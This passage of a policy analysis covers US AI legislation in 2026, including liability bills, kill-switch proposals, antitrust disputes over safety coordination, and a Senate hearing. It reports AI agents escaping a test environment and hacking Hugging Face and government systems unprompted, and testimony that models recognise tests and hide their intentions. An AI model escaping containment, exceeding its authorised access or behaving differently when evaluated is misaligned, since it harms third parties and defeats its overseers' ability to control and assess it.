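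Critics also complain that liability burdens small developers most. The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, and its definition of an AI system covers any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to support decisions, which could include a complex spreadsheet. A two-person startup could go bankrupt defending a case it would have won. The bill excuses developers of open models from strict liability only for harm caused "solely" by a substantial modification that they could not reasonably have anticipated. That exception may not apply when somebody removes a model's safeguards, because anyone who publishes a model's weights can anticipate that this will happen.

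Small developers would usually face fewer lawsuits, though, because lawyers who are paid out of the winnings rarely sue a company with no money, and a product with few users usually injures few people. Liability, unlike licensing, also does not require newcomers to wait for an official's permission. But the deployer rule would give customers a new reason to prefer large companies. If a hospital chose a startup over Google and the startup went bankrupt, the hospital might have to pay for the startup's mistakes. Congress could remove most of that advantage by letting small developers satisfy the rule with insurance, if insurers were willing to sell it.

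## July to October 2026: AI agent incidents, new bills and blocked votes

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, disclosed an attack on its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had left a test environment meant to isolate them. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

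Nextgov reported that by the end of September, OpenAI's agents had reached data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to enter an Education Department website. They had also entered Australian government systems. Nobody at the companies had asked the agents to attack anyone. Johnson (2026) wrote in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that such incidents went from unprecedented to "seemingly routine" within weeks.

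In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human survival. A former Anthropic researcher said the leading companies knew that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI the same week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

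Members of Congress used the attack to promote very different kinds of bills. On the day OpenAI admitted its agents' role, Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act and cited the incident as a reason for it. AGENT stands for "Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer", which are terms from competition policy. The attack can't have inspired the bill, because Warner had published a draft on June 29, more than two weeks before anyone outside the companies had heard of the attack. About a week after Warner introduced his bill, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill much more closely related to the incident. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

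### The September letter and the leaders' answers

Hawley and Blumenthal had been waiting almost a year for a vote on their testing bill. In the letter that Axios published on September 15, they told congressional leaders that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do to computer systems. They wrote that Congress could not put off legislation on frontier AI "much longer".

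They had a point, because a year earlier opponents could dismiss loss of control as speculation. But the Hugging Face attack began during OpenAI's own tests, and the bill bans only deploying an untested model. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI could have run the same tests without waiting for the Department of Energy, though the department might have examined the model earlier and warned OpenAI about it.

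John Thune, the majority leader, did not schedule a vote. He was working on a different AI bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. Speaker Johnson and President Trump had stated their positions before the letter became public. Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day Trump wrote on his social network that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, as Solender reported. He added that China's president had promised to do nothing to hinder AI. The House was about to begin a six-week recess that would end after the election.

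In the same post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Amodei had said on September 12 that the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen anything like it, according to Stanciuc. The executives may have been frightened, but even a selfish company could prefer a rule that also binds its competitors, because it would lose customers to them if it slowed down alone. An antimonopolist might see the executives' request as the start of a cartel.

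The executives' support did not lead the Senate to act. Members of both parties told the Associated Press that week that they expected no action. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the other things Congress had failed to finish and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", and the attack on a company by 700 agents had apparently not been one.

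### The September 30 hearing

Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents in the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

Hawley said he was unsure that AI would cause human extinction. He was worried about the attacks that had already happened and angry at how the companies had responded. He said executives announced that their product was out of control and then added, "But we're not responsible for it." LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also refused their request for an exemption from antitrust law and objected that they wanted to write the regulations themselves. A senator can support strict rules on AI on these grounds without accepting any forecast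 about superintelligence, simply by believing that a company should be responsible for what its product does.

His witnesses were much more alarmed. Kokotajlo said that AI now wrote almost all of the leading companies' code, and he gave it a 50 percent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. He expected the companies to eventually run swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted Congress to make the companies share their incident logs with outsiders and disclose how much of their computing power went to research on controlling AI. He also wanted the government to shift computing power away from automating AI research, which goes well beyond anything in Hawley's bills.

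Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, warned that models were getting better at noticing when someone was testing them and could hide their intentions. He proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would work inside a company while it developed a model, with the same access as its employees. If he is right, a government test shortly before release could be the easiest kind for a model to recognize. The testing bill calls for blind evaluations "where feasible" and lets the department ask for materials early, but it doesn't put evaluators inside the companies.

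Hobbhahn also wanted developers to preserve a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces while working on a task. Investigators can read this to learn why an agent acted as it did. He told the senators that in as little as 12 months, models might reason in a language people cannot understand, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* by the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026).

Chris Painter, the president of METR, also testified, as did Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. Gaudette described attackers who had used an AI model against a water utility. Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, human criminals were in charge, and the existing law against hacking plainly applies to them.

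Hawley's Republican colleagues mostly talked about China. Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears but said the country must keep innovating to avoid falling behind. Kokotajlo's answer was that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would also slow China's progress, presumably because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. The race with China is also a weaker argument against punishing hacks than against pausing development. An agent that breaks into the Census Bureau does not help the United States compete, although the precautions needed to stop it may take some time.

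Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, fraud and harm to children. Ohm had told the senators that no law required AI companies to report an attack on their most advanced models or an adversary's use of them. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, complained about the same gap. Hawley might therefore find it easiest to win other Republican votes for a reporting rule.

The Democrats wanted binding standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments could turn out to be "just empty declarations". Blumenthal again urged support for the testing bill, according to Roll Call.

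### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, the day after the hearing, Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking.

The 1986 law punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or go beyond the access they have. The Justice Department expects its prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. That is fairly easy when a person writes a program to break into a bank, but if a company's AI agents break in and nobody at the company wanted them to, no human seems to have had the guilty state of mind.

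Ohm used OpenAI's own reports on the summer's events to illustrate the problem. He told the subcommittee that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the reports "would read like a criminal indictment". He thought criminal law had a part to play, but warned that legislators had written its intent requirements for human perpetrators. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not bring charges under the current statute.

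Some lawyers disagree. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity attorney, argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had no idea its agents might do this. After the third or fourth, he said, it is hard to call a repeat anything but knowing. His argument makes some intuitive sense, but knowing that a product might hack somebody falls short of intending a particular break-in, and courts usually read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly.

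Civil suits face a different obstacle. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets people sue over damage from hacking, but it excludes claims over the negligent design or manufacture of software, which is mostly what a victim of a rogue agent would be alleging.

Hawley and Murphy's act would deal with intent by treating operators and developers separately. According to 葉, an operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both, including for conspiracy and attempt. If the act makes a developer's failure a violation of the 1986 law, private victims could presumably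 also sue, though that depends on what happens to the sentence about negligent design.

The rule for developers is stricter than the one Hawley had described two days earlier, when he spoke of liability for reckless design. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk, but someone who "should have known" about a risk may never have thought about it. Lawyers call that negligence, and American law rarely makes it a crime, though negligent pollution can lead to prison under the Clean Water Act. A defendant would certainly argue that "reasonable safeguards" is too vague a phrase to justify a prison sentence.

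Murphy said that executives could go to jail if their products did damage. This is the bill's most populist feature, and it may also be sound policy, since a fine that looks enormous to the public can be small for a company with OpenAI's revenue. But to convict an executive, prosecutors would normally have to tie the failure to that person, for example by showing that the executive had rejected a request for better monitoring. That could be very hard in a company where hundreds of people share responsibility for a model.

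Judging by its sponsors' announcement, the bill applies regardless of size or market power, so even a two-person company could break it. But its rule for operators would help small businesses that build on someone else's model. A shop that rents an agent from Google to manage its inventory would rarely know that the agent would hack a supplier, so most of the risk would stay with Google. The AI LEAD Act divides risk between developers and deployers in a similar way.

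Amending a criminal statute also has a tactical advantage because the bill, like the GUARD Act, would ordinarily go to the Judiciary Committee, where Cruz is only a member.

### An agent that hacks during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI had an incident similar to this hypothetical case. A company tests how well an unreleased model can hack by running 500 copies in a closed environment with practice targets. Some of the copies get out and damage the computers of a hospital supplier, which loses $3 million. In October, Anthropic also reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during its evaluations.

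Under the current law, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company knew about the unauthorized access. No one did, so the case would probably fail.

Under Hawley and Murphy's act, the company would be both the operator and the developer. As an operator it would have a good defense, because it believed that the environment was closed and so did not know that the agents would hurt anybody. Its defense as a developer would be much weaker, because it was running the test to measure the model's ability to hack and could hardly deny knowing that the model might be able to. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

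A jury would probably hear about how well the company had isolated the test, whether anyone was watching while it ran, how fast the staff could stop it and what they had changed after earlier escapes. The company could argue that its precautions were as good as anyone else's in the industry, which would help but might not be enough. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tugs then had none, but the judge thought an entire industry could be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

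Unlike the testing bill, the act would therefore cover carelessness inside a company before it releases anything. Many safety researchers consider that period the most dangerous. The act would also need no computing threshold that has to be kept up to date, because an attack triggers it, whatever the size of the training run.

The act might discourage testing, because a company that looks for hacking ability creates a written record of what it knew. The words "should have known" reduce this problem, since a company that avoided looking could still be liable, but they don't remove it. The greater worry is that the act would discourage disclosure. The public knows so much about the July attack because OpenAI reported it and METR investigated it, and Ohm's joke about the indictment depends on how candid those accounts were. The next company's lawyers might advise it to write down less. Aviation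 regulators faced this problem decades ago, and they waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Congress could do something similar for AI developers while keeping the penalties for those who conceal an attack.

Failed attacks could also be harder to prosecute, because the law of attempt generally requires that the defendant intended to commit the crime. If the agents had failed to break into the hospital supplier's systems, the company might have escaped liability even though its poor safeguards had created the same danger. OpenAI's agents reportedly tried and failed to break into the Education Department's systems.

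Ohm himself suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the anti-hacking law when an agent commits an attack, which the supplier in this example could use to recover its $3 million. He also wanted strict liability, but LaCasse reports that he would apply it to serious physical injury or death. If the damage delayed an operation and a patient died, the family would not need to prove that the safeguards were inadequate. Ohm thought that the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, along with the states' ordinary injury law, could already support some civil cases.

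The act is poorly suited to models with public weights, because their developers can't monitor the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. A court could decide that publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking is unreasonable in itself, which would effectively ban such releases. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had written to policymakers asking them not to prohibit open models, arguing that these help defenders and make AI more transparent. Amodei thought open models were more likely to do the opposite. Small companies that depend on free models have the most to lose from a strict reading, so a bill aimed at the largest companies could strengthen those that sell access to closed models.

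### Four other proposals in the Senate

At the time of Hawley's hearing, the proposal with the best chance of passing came from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge that decision in federal court. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based mostly on Senate aides, says the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. They had not published a text.

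In one respect, this draft was stronger than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would let a company release a model that failed every test. Cruz, the chief opponent of AI regulation in the Senate, may have been willing to consider the draft because it would also have given him federal preemption of state AI laws, which he had failed to get in 2025. He also described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a much narrower worry than Hawley's.

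The merit of that exchange depends largely on which harms a person fears. California's SB 53 makes developers disclose their safety plans but cannot stop a release, so somebody who cares only about catastrophes might give it up in return for a federal power to block dangerous models. The same preemption clause, if it was broad, could also override state laws on chatbots, hiring and artists' voices, and the federal draft offered little in return for those. Hawley had rejected every version of the 2025 moratorium and had no obvious reason to like this preemption clause.

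The talks broke down over how far the bill should go and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. But Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns the day before, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Cantwell had led the campaign against the moratorium, and it would have been hard to persuade other Democrats to back a deal without her. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar had both said the committee would take no action before the election, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated by that".

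Kennedy proposed a far simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). It would require AI companies to build in a way to shut their systems down. The companies, not the government, would control the switch (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Kennedy thought this was the only idea that could pass soon. On September 16 he asked for unanimous consent.

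Rand Paul objected. He said the next day that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", and that senators should first hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). His complaint about the procedure is reasonable, but the Commerce Committee was the natural place for that debate, and Cruz had canceled an AI markup there before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Kennedy concluded that Republicans had "no appetite" to do anything.

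Paul had joined Hawley in opposing the ban on state AI laws in 2025. A libertarian who wants Washington to leave the states alone can easily oppose such a ban, and will then vote against federal safety rules for much the same reason. More senators therefore helped defeat the ban than were willing to regulate AI at the federal level.

A kill switch also probably wouldn't have helped much in July. OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which suggests that the hard part was finding out whose agents were responsible, and a company has to know that before it can decide to use the switch. Even then, the company could hesitate to shut down a product that earns millions of dollars a day. A kill-switch rule would still be an easy, worthwhile precaution for models that run on a developer's own servers, though it would do nothing about copies of an open model. Unless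 Congress added an express preemption clause, the rule would also leave most state laws in force, because a company can comply with both.

On September 29, Warner sought unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. Cruz objected, according to the account in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Cruz had objected to Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023 because he thought it was too broad. This time he also had his own bill to protect, and passing Warner's would have taken away his best chance of getting preemption in exchange for safety rules. That would have been enough reason to object, though it may not have been why he did. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill after the election.

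Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban superintelligence altogether. Congress would make the decision in advance, and regulators would have to work out when a company was about to break the law. That would be difficult, because developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Regulators would need an earlier warning sign, such as the size of the training run or how much of the research AI was doing, and companies would dispute each one. The argument about competition with China also applies more directly to the ban than to any of the other bills. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Sanders believes, losing the race to build it is not the main danger, but an American law alone would not stop the race. On September 16, the day Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, Sanders held a briefing with AI researchers to build support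 for the ban, though nobody expected it to reach the floor.

The senators disagreed most about who should decide that a model is too dangerous. Sanders would have Congress decide. The Cruz and Klobuchar draft gave the decision to the government, subject to review by judges, and Kennedy left it with the company. Hawley's two bills don't assign the decision to anyone. The testing bill collects evidence for a later Congress, and under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a jury decides after an attack whether the company had been careful enough. That is a consistent position for someone who, like Hawley, distrusts both regulators and executives, but it is less reassuring if the first serious attack does the most harm.

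### The White House accord

On September 29, while the Senate was blocking Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson met privately with AI executives at the White House. The executives signed commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Under the commitments, every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and should adopt the listed "layers of controls and audits". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

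The testing bill would have the Energy Department examine the models, whereas the accord lets companies choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors who depend on their clients for income have an obvious reason to be lenient, which is how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. A company that refused to take part in the government's program would owe at least $1 million a day, but the accord has no penalty for dropping out. The accord also gives victims of rogue agents no new right to sue.

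The accord does have some advantages. It will put auditors into the companies within months, while none of the Senate's bills had reached a committee vote by the end of October. Internal controls can also cover what a company does with a model before release. The Hugging Face attack took place in that period, and the testing bill's ban on deployment does not apply to it. If a company falsely claims to have independent audits, the Federal Trade Commission could also treat the claim as deceptive, although a commission led by Trump's appointees may be reluctant to embarrass companies that signed an agreement with him.

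Hawley and Blumenthal had already rejected the idea behind the accord when they wrote that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Antimonopolists have a further reason to dislike it, because a few of the largest companies agreed on the rules for their industry in a private meeting with the president. Smaller competitors do not bear the accord's costs, but they will have little say if its standards later become law. The standards could become law without a vote on the accord itself. If Congress passed the AI Agent Accountability Act, courts would have to decide what "reasonable safeguards" are, and the companies' lawyers would first cite the accord, which the companies helped to write.

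## September to December 2026: antitrust law, safety cooperation and plans for the next Congress

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that government mediation would help, and that the leading developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver to have certain safety conversations with each other.

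His request put the safety and antimonopoly agendas in direct conflict. Many safety researchers want the leading developers to slow down together, but antitrust law exists largely to stop leading companies from agreeing to compete less.

### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products. The ban covers only agreements. If Anthropic delays a model and Google then decides independently to delay its own, neither has violated Section 1.

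Suppose one company discovers that its agents can escape from test environments through a flaw in widely used software, and warns its competitors. The warning makes everyone's products safer and nobody has promised to compete less, so it is probably legal. The companies might also adopt a common test for the ability to escape, each promising not to release a model that fails. That resembles an industry standard, which courts usually allow if it has a sound technical basis and isn't a way to shut out rivals. But if the companies agreed to halve the computing power they used for training, customers would get weaker models than competition would have given them, and a court might treat the agreement much like one between oil producers to pump less oil.

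Good motives would be a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Lawyers for the AI companies would have to argue instead that customers want safe models, and that working together produces a better product.

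### Altman's answer and the subscribers' lawsuit

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman backed Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But he disagreed about the waiver, and said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

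Amodei and Altman could both be right about the law. Companies can share a good deal of safety research without a waiver, but an agreed slowdown is much riskier. The danger to OpenAI depends on what the three companies were discussing.

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, Buist v. Anthropic, in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They accused the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for an injunction and three times their losses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The suit relies on executives' public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance.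 They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and after the engineers' case they may not need to. Proving an agreement is harder, because executives can publicly support the same policy without promising each other anything. Asking the government for an exemption is also legal in itself, since courts have long protected competitors who lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition.

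The subscribers must also show they lost something. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' products. That will be difficult to prove if no company has yet delayed a model or made it worse because of the alleged agreement. Even if a court found that 10 million subscribers had each lost $5, the companies would owe $150 million after damages were tripled, which they could easily afford. An injunction that stopped them from talking about safety would matter far more.

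### Exemption or guidance

Some members of Congress were working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, backed a bill to let AI companies share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill and had secured a place for it earlier in the year (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued for legislation so that fear of lawsuits would not keep companies from legitimate work on security risks.

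The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for a narrow exemption. It lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. A similar rule for AI could cover the software flaw warning in the earlier example, but it would not cover an agreement to train smaller models.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competing AI companies needed special protection from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and cited the engineers'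 case. A third said the developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the companies already have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended one option, a business review letter. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. The letter doesn't bind anyone else, so subscribers could still sue over a plan the department had approved. Only Congress could give the companies full protection from private lawsuits like Buist.

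The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a compromise. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a legal defense against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. An AI agreement could work similarly, and could include smaller developers and a fixed end date. But the Trump administration would have to sponsor it, and has dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

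Trump's approval of the White House accord of September 29 would not protect companies from antitrust claims if they used the accord as a basis for agreeing to slow down. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that oil companies could fix prices because federal officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. Signing the accord is probably safe under antitrust law, because it makes each company responsible for its own technology.

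### What the senators said about a waiver

At the Judiciary Committee on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, Hawley rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies. "Absolutely not," he said, asking whether a few of the most powerful companies in history wanted one "so that they can, what, collude together?" Politico reported the remarks, and Mark (2026) reposted the report in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Hawley repeated his refusal two weeks later at his hearing on rogue agents.

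Ted Cruz, unusually, agreed with him. Cruz called the executives' position "just lunacy" and said, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't." He objected to more than the waiver, accusing the executives of wanting control of the government to "lock in our monopoly status". He could use the same argument against licensing or compulsory testing. Hawley sees the companies' power as a reason to regulate them, while Cruz can cite it as a reason to distrust any regulation they ask for.

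Elizabeth Warren wrote in a Substack note on November 2 that frontier models "are not exempt from the laws already on the books" and that Congress should do more to protect people (Warren, 2026). She was comparing AI companies to polluters and did not mention the waiver, but her record suggests she would oppose a broad one. Richard Blumenthal's and Amy Klobuchar's positions are less clear. Both sponsored the 2021 antitrust bills, but a senator could support those bills and still let companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw.

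Outside Congress, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposed ways to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Congress could avoid much of the dispute by requiring precautions itself. If a law required every developer to hold back a model that failed a certain test, the companies would not need to agree among themselves, and a small competitor would have the same duty as Google. Hawley's position is therefore coherent, since he opposes private coordination and supports binding rules. But he had not got those rules through Congress, and his testing bill would not hold back a model that failed. Until Congress acts, refusing a waiver leaves each company to decide how much business it will risk by slowing down alone. That is a real drawback of the antimonopoly position if the danger is as close as Amodei believes.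 A broad waiver, however, could let three or four companies decide how fast everyone gets better AI, and a competitor outside the talks could do nothing about it.

### What the November elections changed

When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, they will chair every committee. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, is next in line to replace Cruz as its chair. Dick Durbin is retiring, so another Democrat will lead Judiciary. Hawley will no longer chair either of his subcommittees. He can still sponsor bills and question witnesses, but he will need a Democrat to call a hearing like the one in September.

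In the week after the election, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass legislation in the roughly six weeks before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). His plans included the moratorium on data centers. The article presented his appeal as a response to the heavy losses Republicans had just suffered, some of them in conservative states.

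Any bill that has not passed by early January will expire with the old Congress. The testing bill has little progress to lose, because it never got a markup. The GUARD Act will lose its 22–0 committee vote and its place on the Senate calendar, and its sponsors will have to start over. A new Congress can move a familiar bill quickly, though, and the testing bill may do better if Cruz no longer chairs the Commerce Committee.

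The party that controls the committees also controls their investigations. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools had acted in unintended ways. Companies can ignore a letter like this from the minority, but a committee chair can issue subpoenas, which are risky to ignore. Greg Casar has said that AI executives should testify under oath, according to the Reuters report on Democrats' plans for AI bills. Hearings could give Congress evidence that the testing bill was supposed to collect, although requesting documents is a poor substitute for having engineers test a model.

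### Van Hollen, Hickenlooper and Schumer

On November 12, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would run against Chuck Schumer for majority leader. A week later, John Hickenlooper sent both men a letter asking for a plan to regulate AI from their first day in the job. His suggestions included outside evaluation of AI systems, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also wanted Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human direction.

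Hickenlooper mentioned competition only briefly. In the letter, he called on Congress to "examine how best to promote competition and open-source innovation" but proposed no particular remedy. He also warned about the concentration of wealth, but his main concern was that the Senate was acting too slowly.

Van Hollen posted a more detailed plan in reply on November 23. He would require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make developers liable for their products and the risks they create. He also wanted shutdown mechanisms, a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let agents escape human control, stronger export controls and closer oversight of how the AI industry finances itself. He said the American Innovation and Choice Online Act deserved consideration by the full Senate, Giella reports.

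That was a pointed choice in a contest with Schumer, who had not brought the same bill to a vote in 2022. Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda that could "hit the ground running" in January, and promised comprehensive legislation on national security, workers and consumers that would keep America at the front of AI innovation. The statement did not commit Schumer to the antitrust bill. Two days after the election, he had also named protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs as a priority.

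The leadership race was undecided on November 23. A public count that Giella cites listed 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three who opposed Schumer without choosing an alternative, and about 31 whose positions were unclear. In a caucus of 56, the winner would need 29 votes. Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan backed Van Hollen.

The senators also disagreed about who should write the rules. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI that would work alongside the Senate's existing committees. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to act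 quickly.

A special committee could build up expertise and prevent one hostile chair from blocking every AI bill, as happened to the testing bill. But unless it had the power to send bills to the floor, Commerce and Judiciary would still have to approve them, and the new committee might only be another place to hold hearings. The Senate can create a select committee by itself, but a joint committee needs the House's agreement.

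### The return of the self-preferencing bill

Klobuchar and Grassley reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in June 2026. The bill would forbid large platforms from favoring their own products, and AI gives them new ways to do so. Google could make Gemini the only assistant that works fully with its search engine or its phones, and Amazon could have a shopping agent recommend Amazon's own goods. Both companies are large enough to be covered under the terms of the 2022 draft.

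A developer such as Anthropic would be harder to cover, because that draft applied only to platforms that other businesses could not easily do without. A chatbot might become such a platform once enough people shopped or booked travel through it. Until then, the bill would mostly protect AI startups from the platforms they depend on.

It would not require anyone to test a model, and it could complicate some safety measures. Suppose Google stopped outside agents from controlling other apps on a phone because some had stolen passwords, but still let its own agent control them. Competitors could call the security concern an excuse to shut them out. Under the 2022 draft, Google could have defended the restriction on security grounds, but it would have had to prove that the restriction was necessary. A safety regulator that had tested the agents could help a court decide who was right. Van Hollen's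 outline does not link the two bills in that way.

### The House FRONTIER Act

House members had meanwhile written a more complete safety bill. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

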